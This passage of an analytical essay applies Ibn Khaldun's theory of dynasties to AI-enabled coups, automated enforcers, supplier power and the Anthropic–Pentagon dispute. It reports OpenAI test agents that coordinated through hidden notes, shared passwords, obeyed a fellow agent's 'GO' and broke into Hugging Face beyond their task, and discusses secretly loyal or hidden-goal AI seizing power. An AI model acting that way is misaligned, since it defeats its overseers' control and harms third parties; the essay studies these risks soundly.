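The leader might not have to hide any of this. In the AXRP podcast interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* (2025), Davidson imagines an American president who says that military AI should naturally obey the commander-in-chief, since nobody has ever asked a drone to check whether an order is legal. Davidson thinks this would violate the spirit of the Constitution, but he isn't confident that its text forbids it. Forethought points out that the existing American rules on autonomous weapons are only a Defense Department directive, which the government could withdraw at any time.

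The human soldiers might object before the change is complete. Fear of replacement turned soldiers against Turan Shah and Osman II, and De Bruin found the same danger when modern rulers create rival forces. This suggests that a ruler who is automating his army would be in the most danger while his soldiers can see that they will be replaced and are still strong enough to prevent it. He might get through this period if the change was gradual and there was a foreign enemy, because officers asking for more drones to win a war may not think of them as their replacements.

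### How few units a coup needs

A leader wouldn't have to automate the whole army. Davidson relies on *Seizing Power* by Naunihal Singh, which explains military coups as a contest over what soldiers expect one another to do. Most soldiers want to avoid a bloodbath and end up on the winning side. They obey a government they dislike because they think everyone else will.

Plotters therefore try to make their victory look certain. They seize a radio station and announce that the senior generals support them. Or they call the commanders together and declare that everyone in the room has agreed to a coup. If nobody objects, each commander leaves believing that the others support it.

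A minority can defeat a larger force that would rather keep the old government. Forethought says a few battalions have been enough in past coups when they could keep other forces from intervening. Davidson suggests that a leader might need only 10% of military AI systems on his side if the other 90% did nothing during the crisis. The figure is only an illustration, but it means the danger could arrive well before full automation.

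Holding power takes more than seizing it. Davidson gives the example of a military regime in Ghana that eventually handed power back because discontent was widespread and the country couldn't function without the co-operation of the rest of society. He thinks a ruler with sufficiently powerful AI could replace the people who refused to co-operate. That would require machines in offices, ports, power stations and farms as well as in the army. A leader who had automated a tenth of his forces might be able to take the capital but then run into the same trouble as Ghana's officers.

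### Twenty units or one decision

An invented example shows what a ruler gains when fewer people have to agree. Suppose a crackdown needs 20 army units, each obeys with a probability of 0.9, and no unit's decision affects any other's. The probability that all of them obey is

$$0.9^{20} \approx 0.12$$

or about 12%. To have a 90% chance of complete obedience, the ruler would need units that each obeyed about 99.5% of the time. If a single controller commands 20 machine units, there is only one human decision. A controller who obeys with a probability of 0.9 gives the ruler a 90% chance. If the ruler controls the machines himself, no one else has to agree.

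The 12% depends heavily on the assumptions that the units decide independently and that the ruler needs every one of them:

| Situation | Chance that the crackdown goes ahead |
|---|---|
| 20 independent units, all of them needed | 12% |
| 20 independent units, any 18 needed | 68% |
| 20 units that all copy the first | 90% |
| 20 machine units under one controller | 90% |

Even if the machines work as intended, as the table assumes, they give the ruler no advantage over units that all copy the first one. Real units fall somewhere between copying and deciding independently, because soldiers watch one another for the reasons Singh describes. A rumour that others will refuse can also lower every unit's willingness at once, leaving the ruler worse off than the 0.9 suggests.

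Commanders' refusals have had different effects. In 1989 Xu Qinxian, who commanded China's 38th Group Army, refused to lead his troops against the protesters in Beijing. His superiors removed him and the crackdown went ahead. When South Korea's president declared martial law in December 2024, several commanders refused orders, and Forethought thinks they probably prevented something worse. Parliament also voted against the decree within hours, so the commanders weren't the only obstacle.

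Putting machines under separate commanders would bring these refusals back. Forethought suggests giving lower-ranking officers control of small groups of autonomous weapons, so that a general would need their cooperation to use a large force. In the invented example, 20 officers with one machine unit each would return the ruler's chances to 12%. Forethought also suggests a ban on firing on the country's own citizens. If the 20 units were copies of one system that reliably followed such a rule, they would probably all refuse.

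### Ibn Khaldun's soldiers and the machines

Forethought's argument applies to the steps in Ibn Khaldun's cycle that involve soldiers. The comparison in this table is an inference that assumes the machines work and obey orders.

| Link in the cycle | Human soldiers | AI enforcers |
|---|---|---|
| Monopoly | The ruler's kinsmen helped him win and expect a share of power | They have no family claim to a share |
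| Replacement | New followers want honours, and old ones grow proud | They need no honours and don't grow proud with long service |
| Softening | The founders' descendants grow up in comfort and cannot fight | They have no upbringing, though they wear out and become obsolete |
| Rising cost | Soldiers' tastes become more expensive, so their pay has to rise | They want no luxuries, though somebody has to pay for power and repairs |
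| Contraction | There are too few reliable men to guard the provinces | The owner can copy the software and build more machines |

AI enforcers would most change the position of the ruler's relatives. In section 17 of chapter 3 of *The Muqaddimah*, the ruler gives his new followers about as much property as he gives most of his own people, which wins over the newcomers and offends his family. A ruler with AI enforcers could dismiss his relatives without promoting anyone in their place. They would still resent it, but they would no longer have troops to command.

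Forethought also expects that a successful coup leader could replace even his closest allies with AI. In Ibn Khaldun's second stage, a ruler who replaces his allies dooms the dynasty because the replacements have a weaker bond with him. If AI obeyed the coup leader more reliably than his allies had, replacing them would make him stronger.

But a ruler needs a way to get started before he has AI enforcers. Ibn Khaldun's conqueror usually comes from outside the government with a group that will die for him. Forethought thinks the people most likely to stage an AI-enabled coup are heads of state, military officials and the leaders of AI companies, who already have authority over an organisation. Such a founder would need a high office or a company more than a tribe. He would still depend on human colleagues until the machines were in place, so he would need some loyalty at the beginning.

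### Cruelty without desertion

In section 22 of chapter 3, Ibn Khaldun gives rulers a practical reason to be mild. He says subjects care about how a ruler treats them, not about his handsome face, good handwriting or sharp mind. If the ruler is eager to punish and keeps count of their sins, they become frightened and protect themselves with lies and tricks, until deceit becomes part of their character. They often abandon him on the battlefield and may conspire to kill him. The subjects of a mild ruler trust him and are willing to die fighting his enemies.

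The Umayyad commander al-Hajjaj illustrates the danger. He ruled Iraq so harshly that an Iraqi army rebelled against him around the year 700. His cruelty had lost him the soldiers he recruited among his subjects, but he survived because he could replace them with troops from Syria.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), a paper on how people could lose influence as AI systems take over their roles, describes a similar restraint on modern governments. Soldiers and police may overthrow a government that does too much harm to the population they come from, or stand aside while others overthrow it. They can also refuse particular orders. The paper argues that AI would weaken both restraints.

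Ibn Khaldun thought that cruel rulers risked desertion in battle. This suggests that machine soldiers would remove that risk, because fear wouldn't make them desert. They would also have no relatives among the victims. *Democracy Dies With The Rifleman*, an essay from an online forum, compares autonomous weapons to the old practice of recruiting police from a different ethnic group. Al-Hajjaj had to send to Syria for such men, but a ruler with factories could make as many machines as he could afford.

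Subjects frightened by a ruler's cruelty would still lie to him, and some would still try to kill him. He might use surveillance to catch them, but Ibn Khaldun also warns in section 22 that a very shrewd ruler is dangerous, because he sees things his subjects don't and demands more than they can do. He cites Muhammad's advice to "follow the pace of the weakest among you". Ibn Khaldun was thinking of a clever man, but a ruler with millions of cameras and AI analysts could easily make the same mistake.

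A ruler who could be cruel with few consequences for himself wouldn't necessarily choose to be. Davidson expects that a president with a robot army would use no more force than he needed, because he would still want people to regard him as legitimate. The drones would probably send protesters home without shooting them all. Even if that is right, the protesters' safety would depend on the president's judgement, because there would be no soldiers who could refuse to fire.

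### Mass armies and political weight

Soldiers who can refuse can also bargain. *Democracy Dies With The Rifleman* extends this to whole populations. It argues that heavily trained armoured horsemen dominated medieval warfare, and that autocracies could supply them more easily than democracies. Gunpowder then made large numbers of ordinary men valuable in war. A knight in his castle could no longer be sure of putting down a peasant revolt or stopping Napoleon's conscripts, so rulers had to take more account of the people they needed as soldiers.

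The essay suggests that smart weapons may reverse this. A state that can mass-produce them might no longer need to be popular to be strong, and robot soldiers might follow orders that people would refuse.

This history is too simple. A commenter on the essay points out that longbows, pikes and guns were challenging cavalry by about 1200 and had clearly succeeded by 1500, long before most of Europe had democracy. Mass armies haven't guaranteed democracy since then either. Imperial Russia conscripted millions of men and gave them very little say in government. The essay itself mentions other explanations for the success of democracies, including that they can raise more tax and change leaders without a civil war.

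Another commenter argues that ordinary people gain power when the best soldiers come from a trained middle class, large enough to matter and wealthy enough to organise. Untrained peasants are too easy to replace. Athens fits this account because its heavy infantry were voters, although a third commenter gives more credit to the poorer men who rowed its warships. Whichever group mattered more, Athens needed its skill and couldn't quickly replace it.

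The middle-class version fits the present better. Ukraine's drone crews are skilled and scarce, which should give them some influence. The commenter contrasts two possible futures. In one, the most effective soldier is a young engineer with a drone, and in the other it is an executive who controls a powerful AI model. The engineer would keep his influence only as long as the drone could not operate without him.

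Blaydes and Chaney made a similar argument about medieval kings, who had to bargain with the nobles who supplied their soldiers. Neither case proves that military service produces political rights. But in both, the ruler has a reason to listen to the people he needs, and full automation would remove that reason.

### Could a hostile population still stop him?

The preprint *Framework for Understanding the Convergence of Geopolitical Fragmentation and AI-Driven Economic Concentration* (2026) makes the boldest version of the loyalty argument. It holds that autonomous weapons, AI surveillance and automated propaganda don't need human co-operation and therefore "cannot be undermined by human dissent". *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) is more careful, arguing that a dictator could use robot police to suppress uprisings, but that automated armies could also make coups more likely,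 because attackers might take control of the machines.

The preprint's conclusion doesn't follow, because persuading soldiers to refuse is only one way dissent can work. People can also block roads, sabotage power lines, hide rebels and destroy whatever the ruler came to take. A commenter on *Democracy Dies With The Rifleman* argues that the hard part of any occupation is convincing people to accept the government, and that robots are no better at this than riflemen. The commenter says no practical number of robots could secure a country's mines against a truly hostile population "unless you are basically willing to kill them all".

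The number of robots may be less of a problem than the commenter thinks. At Northern Ireland's level of 20 police and soldiers per 1,000 people, a country of 20 million would need 400,000. If each works 1,800 hours a year, about 82,000 robots running day and night could supply the same hours. The robots would cost about $13 billion a year at $18 an hour, or about $720 million at $1 an hour. This assumes that they do police work as well as people and never stop for repairs, and nobody can build such robots today.

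But even a force that dense didn't bring peace to Northern Ireland. The conflict lasted about thirty years and ended in a political agreement. The case supports the commenter's claim that force can't produce consent, but it also shows that a government can hold a territory for decades without the consent of many of its residents.

One reply is that the ruler may not need consent. A government that lives on taxes from workers and businesses loses a great deal when the population turns against it, but one that gets its wealth from mines and automated factories needs only to protect those sites. This becomes harder the more people the sites still employ, because any worker can slow production or let rebels in.

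Another commenter says the dispute depends on whether the ruler is willing to kill or displace people. This point connects the objection to section 22. Human armies have carried out many massacres, but a ruler who ordered one has always had to worry that some of his soldiers would refuse, desert or turn on him. Obedient machines would make this much less of a worry. A hostile population would therefore have more power over a ruler who wanted a living, productive country than over one who wanted only the land and the resources under it.

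## Whose orders AI enforcers would follow

Obedient machines would free a ruler from worrying about desertion, but only if he is the one they obey. They would still run on software that other people wrote, and their orders would reach them over networks that other people maintain. The ruler's control could fail in four ways:

- The system misreads his instructions or goes beyond them.
- It secretly serves someone else.
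- An outsider takes it over.
- It refuses an order.

Human soldiers have failed rulers in all these ways too, but a ruler could usually guess the reason, such as missed pay or relatives among the rebels. With an AI system, the cause may lie in training that even its makers do not fully understand.

### Agents that went beyond their task

In July 2026, AI agents built by OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Nobody had told them to. (An agent is an AI system that uses software tools to carry out a task in many steps.) According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company was testing how well its models could exploit software flaws. Each agent was supposed to solve a puzzle alone and without internet access.

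Some of the puzzles may have had no solution. OpenAI's models had never correctly answered 198 of the 898, and agents stuck on these rarely gave up. They had found they could leave notes for one another in a storage service meant for software packages. In the first note, in May, an agent asked whether anyone had a missing file. By July the agents were using such notes to share passwords and divide up the work, and some called themselves a "swarm". They attacked Hugging Face because they expected to find answers there.

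Most of them already had the right answer. They had read that the test would also check how they got it, so they kept looking for a way to satisfy the checker. OpenAI's version of the test did not include that check, and the attack did not improve their scores.

The caliph al-Mu'tasim isolated his guards at Samarra, and they formed a group of their own. OpenAI's agents were also meant to be isolated, but they co-operated and eventually gained administrator control of one of the company's research clusters. The parallel is an inference, and it has limits. The agents' co-operation developed in days and rested on what each could get from the others, whereas the solidarity Ibn Khaldun describes takes years of shared danger and makes men willing to die for each other. Nothing in OpenAI's account suggests that the agents wanted to rule anybody.

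The agents also behaved differently from one another. Some withdrew from the group, and one called the attack "clearly unethical". Another stopped because it recognised that the attack was unauthorised, but continued after a fellow agent posted the word "GO" with a six-minute deadline, which it treated as permission. The last case would alarm a commander, because the agent that gave the order had no authority to do so.

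The people in charge were slow to react. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed or failed to act on several warning signs. In its longer technical report, OpenAI says that on 27 June its staff traced suspicious activity to one of these tests and decided they did not need to stop it. According to CyberScoop's *OpenAI*, the company concluded that the breach was as much a failure of alignment (making a system behave as its makers intend) as of security.

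In its August account, OpenAI says it paused some training of its latest models after the incident. Its largest planned training run was still on hold while it checked its safeguards on smaller runs. It also began to require monitoring of its upcoming Astra models' written reasoning whenever they used tools.

### From a test to an army

The incident is weak evidence about how often a military system would disobey. OpenAI had switched off safeguards to measure what its models could do, and the model mainly responsible was a prototype it never meant to release. The company later repeated this kind of test with the instructions and software of its public ChatGPT product, and found that the tendency to break into other systems could fall more than a hundredfold. The tasks were also software puzzles, so they provide little evidence about whether a robot would arrest the wrong man or fire into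 a crowd.

But a hundredfold improvement may not be enough for an army. Suppose, for illustration, that a system exceeds its orders on one mission in ten during tests, and on one in a thousand with all its safeguards running. In an army that flew 10,000 missions a day, it would still exceed its orders about ten times a day. Most of these cases might be harmless, but a ruler would be unwise to use these machines as bodyguards.

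OpenAI's test is better evidence about when control fails. The agents crossed their limits when they had hard tasks, plenty of time and no approved way to give up. Soldiers often receive orders of this kind, such as to hold a town that can't be defended. A military system would also face an enemy trying to deceive it, which the test did not include.

OpenAI says that the monitoring it now uses would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. That is plausible, but it is the company's own judgement in hindsight. Two research groups, METR and Redwood Research, investigated independently, but OpenAI asked them to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). The public therefore depends mostly on OpenAI's account of what happened in May and June.

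### Secret loyalty and capture

A secretly loyal AI system may work perfectly, but for someone other than the ruler. Forethought describes systems that appear to put the law and the public first while covertly advancing the interests of a small group. It thinks the heads of AI companies are the most likely to create them, though officials or a foreign government might too. The evidence that such systems are possible comes from laboratory demonstrations of models that conceal a goal until they can act on it.

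New sultans in Egypt also inherited soldiers loyal to another master. But everyone knew which sultan had bought and freed which men, so the new one could exile their leaders and move the rest out of the Citadel. A ruler whose machines were secretly loyal to someone else would not know he had a problem. Forethought warns that inspectors might not find out either, particularly if they were technically far behind the company that built the machines. It recommends that independent groups audit the systems and that governments buy military AI from several suppliers.

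The machines might also obey no human. Forethought considers a case in which AI systems with hidden aims of their own help a plotter seize power, then take it from him. Al-Muntasir's fate at Samarra is a partial precedent. Officers killed his father for him, and they were widely blamed when he himself died within about a year.

Capture by an outsider differs from secret loyalty because the machines obey the ruler until someone breaks in. A rival who wanted a sultan's regiment had to win over its officers, or buy its youngest recruits and finish their training himself. This took time and gave the sultan a chance to hear about it. An intruder who gained control of the system that sends the orders could take over thousands of machines at once, and would not have to overcome any attachment to the ruler.

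In OpenAI's incident, AI agents gained control of a research cluster at one of the leading AI companies, so a palace network is unlikely to be safe merely because it is important. Armies isolate their systems more carefully than research laboratories do, so the break-in doesn't show that military networks would be as easy to break into. But isolating a machine from outside messages makes it harder to recall as well as harder to steal.

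### Machines that put the law first

Refusal differs from the other failures because some people want to build it in. In *Law-Following AI* (2025), a law review article, Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues argue that developers should design agents that refuse illegal orders, and that governments should use only such agents in positions of great power. They worry about "AI henchmen", agents that would break the law whenever it served the person they worked for. Human henchmen at least fear prison, but a machine may not. Under their proposal, the law would place duties directly on the agents, without necessarily giving them rights.

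In Ibn Khaldun's terms, this would be a new kind of follower. A kinsman who defies the king usually wants a share of the throne, and a guard who defies him wants more pay. A machine that refused to arrest members of parliament would want neither, so the ruler would face a check on his power but not a rival for it. (The comparison is an inference.)

Deciding what the law requires is difficult when a president and the courts disagree, and an AI enforcer may have only seconds to do it. O'Keefe and colleagues leave much of this problem to further research. A ruler who controls the legislature could also change the law before giving the order. Law-following AI would therefore protect people most in countries that already have independent courts, and least under a ruler whose decrees are law.

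Anthropic has tried a broader test in its constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, which describes how the company wants the model to think and behave. The constitution notes that people who seized power illegitimately have always needed many others to co-operate. It asks Claude to regard itself as one of these "many hands" and to refuse to help such people, as a soldier might refuse to fire on peaceful protesters, even if the request comes from Anthropic.

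The constitution asks Claude to judge legitimacy by whether someone gains power through a fair process, remains accountable to courts, elections and a free press, and acts openly. These criteria would catch some abuses that a compliant parliament had made legal, but applying them takes much more judgement than applying a list of crimes. A government may also reasonably ask who gave a company the right to define legitimacy.

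Claude is supposed to decline as a conscientious objector would, without lying to the people in charge or sabotaging their work. Such a refusal would deny a plotter Claude's help, but would not stop him from using another AI system. The constitution covers Anthropic's general-access models, and the company says that some specialised models do not fully fit it. An army would probably want a specialised model.

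In Ibn Khaldun's account, belief led Muhammad's companions to hold to a principle even when nobody was enforcing it. Anthropic hopes that training can do the same for a model. The Hugging Face incident is a discouraging precedent, although it involved another company's models. Some agents refused, but enough others continued for the attack to succeed.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

The question of refusal has reached court in a dispute between Anthropic and the US defence department, which the government now calls the Department of War. Most of the facts here come from Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California.

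American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. Anthropic's terms for the Defence Department always ruled out lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. In autumn 2025 the department demanded that Anthropic allow "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic gave up most of its other restrictions but kept those two.

Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare. He also said that AI makes possible forms of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. He accepted that the department makes military decisions, and offered to help it switch suppliers if it found the terms unacceptable.

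The defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, met him on 24 February 2026. Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" but said that other suppliers had never raised such concerns, and that none of them would hold a veto over the department. He gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he would declare the company a supply chain risk, which would bar it from defence work, or use emergency powers to force it to provide Claude without restrictions. These threats were hard to reconcile, because the first implied that Claude was a danger to national security and the second that it was essential to it.

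Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump told every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced the designation, which he formally issued on 3 March under two laws.

The department argues that an army cannot fight with equipment whose maker reserves the right to object. Emil Michael, its technology chief, wrote that Anthropic might disable or alter the model during an operation. He also said that the company had expected officials to call it in real time if they needed an exception to its limits. *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (Thayer, 2026), from a think tank close to the administration, argues that this kind of control creates uncertainty in operations. Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, wrote in a post quoted by MeriTalk that operational control belongs to the commander-in-chief and the department, "not a tech company".

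This is close to Ibn Khaldun's test for royal authority, which is that nobody stronger stands above the ruler. Democratic principles also support it, because Americans elect their president but cannot vote out the head of Anthropic.

### Two courts, two answers

On 27 August Lin ruled that the designation was illegal under one of the two laws, and that the government had punished Anthropic for criticising it. She found that the company cannot see how the department uses Claude, and cannot alter the model or shut it down after delivery. The two limits were only promises in a contract. The department had dropped its claim that Anthropic had a way back into the system, and conceded that Claude was no riskier than other AI models of its kind.

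On 25 September, the federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the designation under the other law. That law covers risks from "any person", whereas the law Lin considered refers to an "adversary". Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* (2026) reports that the majority thought Anthropic's way of training Claude could constrain military operations even if the company never touched the model again.

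The judges accepted that the department reasonably feared people could die if the model refused to co-operate during an operation. Part of the evidence was that Claude had once refused to answer researchers' questions at a government agency, according to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026). That refusal is weak evidence for a fear about combat. According to Lin's order, the agency was the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, and Anthropic worked promptly to solve the problem. The dissenting judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, thought the law required malice, which nobody had shown.

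Lin's findings do not address the majority's valid point that a supplier has already shaped how a model behaves, even if it later loses all access to it. At a hearing in May, Judge Neomi Rao called the technology "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. But every supplier shapes its models through training, so the same reasoning would justify distrusting all suppliers.

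The case was still open in late November 2026. The department may exclude Claude from its contracts, but Lin's injunction still blocks the wider ban. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*), and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026) expects the court to agree to a rehearing because it has reversed rulings in the executive's favour in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*).

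Michael told CNBC on 20 November that Anthropic was still "definitely" a risk and that the department did not use Claude for "war activities". Freedom Bunker's repost of the interview, *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), cites CNBC as reporting that the military had used Anthropic's models in the Iran war even after talks with the company collapsed.

### Who should set the limits

"All lawful uses" sounds similar to law-following AI, except that the department wanted to decide for itself what was lawful, while a law-following system would check whether a use was lawful. Such a system still would not have satisfied Anthropic, which objected to mass surveillance partly because the law might permit it.

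*Judge Rules DOD Unlawfully Retaliated Against Anthropic* (2026), from the digital rights group EFF, blames Congress for leaving the public's privacy to the "whims of private companies". This is the most persuasive position in the dispute, because a statute would bind every supplier and administration, and the legislators who wrote it would have to face voters. The Defense Department's strongest argument is about who may limit the commander-in-chief, and it would not apply to limits that Congress had passed.

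In the meantime, one supplier's refusal is a weak check. Hegseth had other suppliers to choose from, and OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the break with Anthropic. When General Xu Qinxian refused orders in 1989, his superiors also found a replacement. The dispute's effect on other companies could matter more. MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement* describes a brief by 17 former officials, who fear that developers will avoid building in safeguards if any limit the Pentagon dislikes can get them blacklisted.

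### When every copy fails together

If a refusal is built into the model, a ruler cannot remove it by dismissing one officer. Every copy has the same training, so all of them may refuse the same order. They may also all misread it, or obey an intruder who has found a single weakness.

For example, suppose a force has 20 units, and in a crisis each human unit or AI model has a 5% chance of failing its ruler through a fault, capture or refusal. Assume that human units fail independently of one another, as do different models, but that copies of the same model always fail together.

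| Force | Chance that at least one unit fails | Chance that every unit fails |
|---|---|---|
| 20 human units | 64% | Practically zero |
| 20 machine units, using four different models equally | 19% | About 1 in 160,000 |
| 20 machine units, all using one model | 5% | 5% |

Buying AI enforcers from four suppliers, rather than relying on a single model, almost removes the ruler's risk that all of them will fail at once, but some of them will fail much more often. A partial failure could still bring him down, since a few battalions have been enough for a coup when nobody stopped them.

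Real forces would fall somewhere between the last two rows, whose assumptions are too simple. OpenAI's agents show that copies of the same model can behave differently when they start with different tasks and read different messages. Rival companies train their models in similar ways on similar material, so the same trick might work on several companies' models.

Citizens, unlike the ruler, would want every copy to refuse an order to fire on them, which favours one model with a very firm rule against it. But if that rule might fail or someone might remove it, citizens are safer with several models under different control. Forethought's advice to use several suppliers helps with that risk, but it helps less against a ruler who can dismiss the suppliers whose models refuse, as Hegseth dismissed Anthropic.

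### Suppliers as the new ministers

A ruler who replaced his soldiers with machines would still depend on the people who build and maintain them. In Ibn Khaldun's terms, these people would be his new clients, and they might take over the government as ministers did under secluded rulers. None of the parties to the Anthropic dispute drew this comparison.

Those ministers controlled what the ruler knew. An AI adviser that summarised every intelligence report and ranked every threat could do the same, even to a ruler who went out in public each day. This could happen without anyone planning it. If the summaries were good, he might stop reading anything else, and then he could not tell when they were wrong.

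Hegseth accused Anthropic of wanting to "seize veto power" over military operations, much as a suspicious king might accuse his vizier. His next move resembles a pattern described in section 18 of the *Muqaddimah*'s third chapter, in which rulers drop able followers who have grown proud and promote humbler ones who make no claims. Ibn Khaldun thought that rulers got worse service as a result. The 17 former officials make a similar point about Anthropic's Mythos model, which the Pentagon is still interested in.

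Some suppliers are also advisers. In September 2026 Hegseth commissioned Project Meridian to recommend how the United States can keep its military advantage. Its leaders include Elon Musk, whose companies sell rockets and AI, and Palmer Luckey, the founder of the arms company Anduril. Watchdog groups have sued for access to its meetings and records. According to IBTimes UK's *Judge Calls Elon Musk and Pete Hegseth's Pentagon Panel 'Entirely Opaque'* (2026), a judge ordered officials on 23 November to preserve the project's messages and described its activities as "closed to the public". The project is secretive, but it works under Michael, and these men only make recommendations, which is far from governing in anyone's name.

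Unlike an AI supplier, a vizier was in the palace every day and commanded the army himself. According to Lin, Anthropic could not even read the questions the department put to Claude. A supplier in that position has influence while it trains a model and again when the customer needs a better one, but very little in between. A company that ran the model on its own computers would be more like a vizier, because it could cut off the service.

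Suppliers can also survive a ruler's anger. Al-Mutawakkil's general Itakh had no other source of support when the caliph turned against him. Anthropic, by contrast, sued the government, won one of its two cases, and went public on 19 November at a value of almost $2 trillion. Ibn Khaldun expected clients to stay with a ruler because they would be nothing without him. A company with millions of other customers doesn't have that reason to stay, though its independence also makes it harder for a ruler to coerce.

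The engineers are a separate group from their employers. Staff of OpenAI and Google filed a brief in their personal capacities supporting Anthropic, a competitor of both companies. People who do the same work and move between the same few companies may develop loyalties that cross company lines, and on Ibn Khaldun's principles, solidarity begins with that kind of contact. Such loyalties are much weaker than a willingness to die for one another, but a ruler would need some of these engineers for as long as his machines needed repair or retraining, and they could refuse him together.

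Ibn Khaldun's ministers needed a child or a weak man on the throne to hold power, and a prince who saw what was happening could have the minister killed and govern for himself. The biggest difference with AI suppliers is that an adult ruler in full command of his government would depend on them as much as a weak one would, because he could not tell what a model would do by inspecting its training. If he got rid of the supplier, he would still have the same model, but fewer people who understood it.

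## Money, succession and challengers under a rule guarded by machines

A ruler who depends on suppliers has to pay them, and Ibn Khaldun thought a king's money ultimately came from treating people fairly. In section 41 of chapter 3 of *The Muqaddimah*, a priest tells King Bahram that a king's power depends on men, men depend on property, property comes only from cultivation, and people cultivate only where there is justice. AI enforcers would replace the men who carry weapons, but a ruler might still need the farmers and taxpayers.

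In section 50, Ibn Khaldun writes that all rulers, Muslims included, put their own hold on power before the general interest. But a selfish king still had a reason to be just, because people who expect to lose their property stop working, and then "it is the dynasty that suffers".

### The intelligence curse

Drago and Laine (2025) argue in *The Intelligence Curse* that governments look after ordinary people because people bring in money and can threaten those in power, and that AI could remove the first of these reasons. A government that lives on workers' taxes gains from building schools, roads and fair courts, which make workers more productive. If AI could do almost every job better and more cheaply, a school would bring in no money, so the government would have no financial reason to fund it.

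The intelligence curse is named after the "resource curse", the tendency of countries rich in oil or minerals to grow more slowly and have more poverty than countries with varied economies. An oil state needs enough workers to get the oil to port, but it gains little from educating everyone else. Drago and Laine expect the intelligence curse to be stronger, because AI could replace those workers too and, unlike oil, would not run out.

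Drago and Laine would also take it as a sign that the curse had begun if governments came to depend on AI companies for revenue about as much as Norway and Saudi Arabia depend on oil. Oil supplies about 30% of state revenue in Norway and 75% in Saudi Arabia. In 2022 corporate taxes made up 11.5% of government revenue in the average country of the OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies. But Norwegians live very well, so a high share can show only that a government could neglect its people and still fund itself.

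Their best evidence is a comparison they quote from the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog. Oman and Equatorial Guinea each earned a little over $8,000 per person from natural resources between 1995 and 2014, and one autocrat had ruled each country since the 1970s. Between 1971 and 2010, child deaths per 1,000 births fell from 159 to 9 in Oman, but only from 263 to 109 in Equatorial Guinea. Eibl and Hertog explain the difference by arguing that rulers spend oil money on welfare when they face a credible threat of revolt, and Oman's sultan had come to power during a rebellion.

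If they are right, the money link depends on the challenger link, because a ruler who no longer needs his subjects' taxes may still look after them out of fear. Drago and Laine reply that AI surveillance and cheap drones would remove that fear too. They think the only countries likely to escape are those that are already well-run democracies, as Norway was when it found oil.

A reader who commented on *The Intelligence Curse* objected that Norway and Congo, two of its examples, differ in too many ways to show that good institutions made the difference. That is fair, since Congo has also had years of war. The reader also thought the argument assumes that a handful of owners would keep controlling AI systems of roughly equal power. This objection is more serious because a government can fund itself with AI revenue for decades only if somebody stays in control of the AI.

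### Who could still cut off the money

Automated production has large costs. Oil keeps its value in the ground, but a data centre loses value within a few years unless its owner keeps buying new chips. It also needs a great deal of electricity. Very few companies can supply the most important parts. The Dutch company ASML sells the machines that print the most advanced chips, and the Taiwanese company TSMC makes most of those chips. A ruler elsewhere would depend on foreigners who could stop selling to him.

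The ruler would also depend on whoever owned the AI companies in his country. Suppose a state collects 100 units of tax and the largest AI company pays half of all the tax on AI.

| Where the revenue comes from | Loss if half the workers' tax stops | Loss if the largest AI company stops paying |
|---|---|---|
| 90 from workers, 10 from AI companies | 45 | 5 |
| 10 from workers, 90 from AI companies | 5 | 45 |

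The ruler could lose the same amount in both rows. But millions of workers find it hard to act together, while a company's board can decide in an afternoon, so the owner would have a stronger bargaining position than the workers ever had.

The ruler could seize the company. Ibn Khaldun says in section 39 that rulers regard their officials' fortunes as their own, because the officials got rich under the dynasty's authority. A president might feel the same about a company that grew on government contracts. But other owners would then stop investing, as the merchants Ibn Khaldun describes do. The ruler would also still need engineers to run what he had taken.

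A ruler who owned the machines would avoid much of the tax problem Ibn Khaldun described. Farmers give up when taxes take most of what they earn, but a machine's output doesn't depend on how much its owner keeps. Spending would still be a problem, because the ruler's family and friends would keep acquiring expensive tastes even if his soldiers had none. That could lead to a crisis if the court's spending grew faster than production.

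### Preserving the founder's aims

A founder dies however much money he has, and Ibn Khaldun expected the founder's grandchildren to forget how he had won power. Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue in *AGI and Lock-in* that AI could prevent such forgetting. Forethought's *Carl Shulman* page dates the paper to October 2022. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do any mental work a person can.

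A computer can copy digital information exactly and compare the copies to correct errors, so a founder's instructions need not change over time. Much more is lost when people pass instructions from one generation to the next. If each generation kept 90% of what the founder meant (an invented figure), about 73% would remain after three handovers and 35% after ten.

Written instructions are ambiguous in situations their author did not foresee. So the founder could also store an AI system that understood what he meant, or a simulation of his own brain if that ever becomes possible, for later systems to consult. The AI systems carrying out his aims could check one another, and any that had drifted from those aims could be restarted from an original copy. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman conclude that such an institution could pursue the same aims for millions of years, and perhaps trillions.

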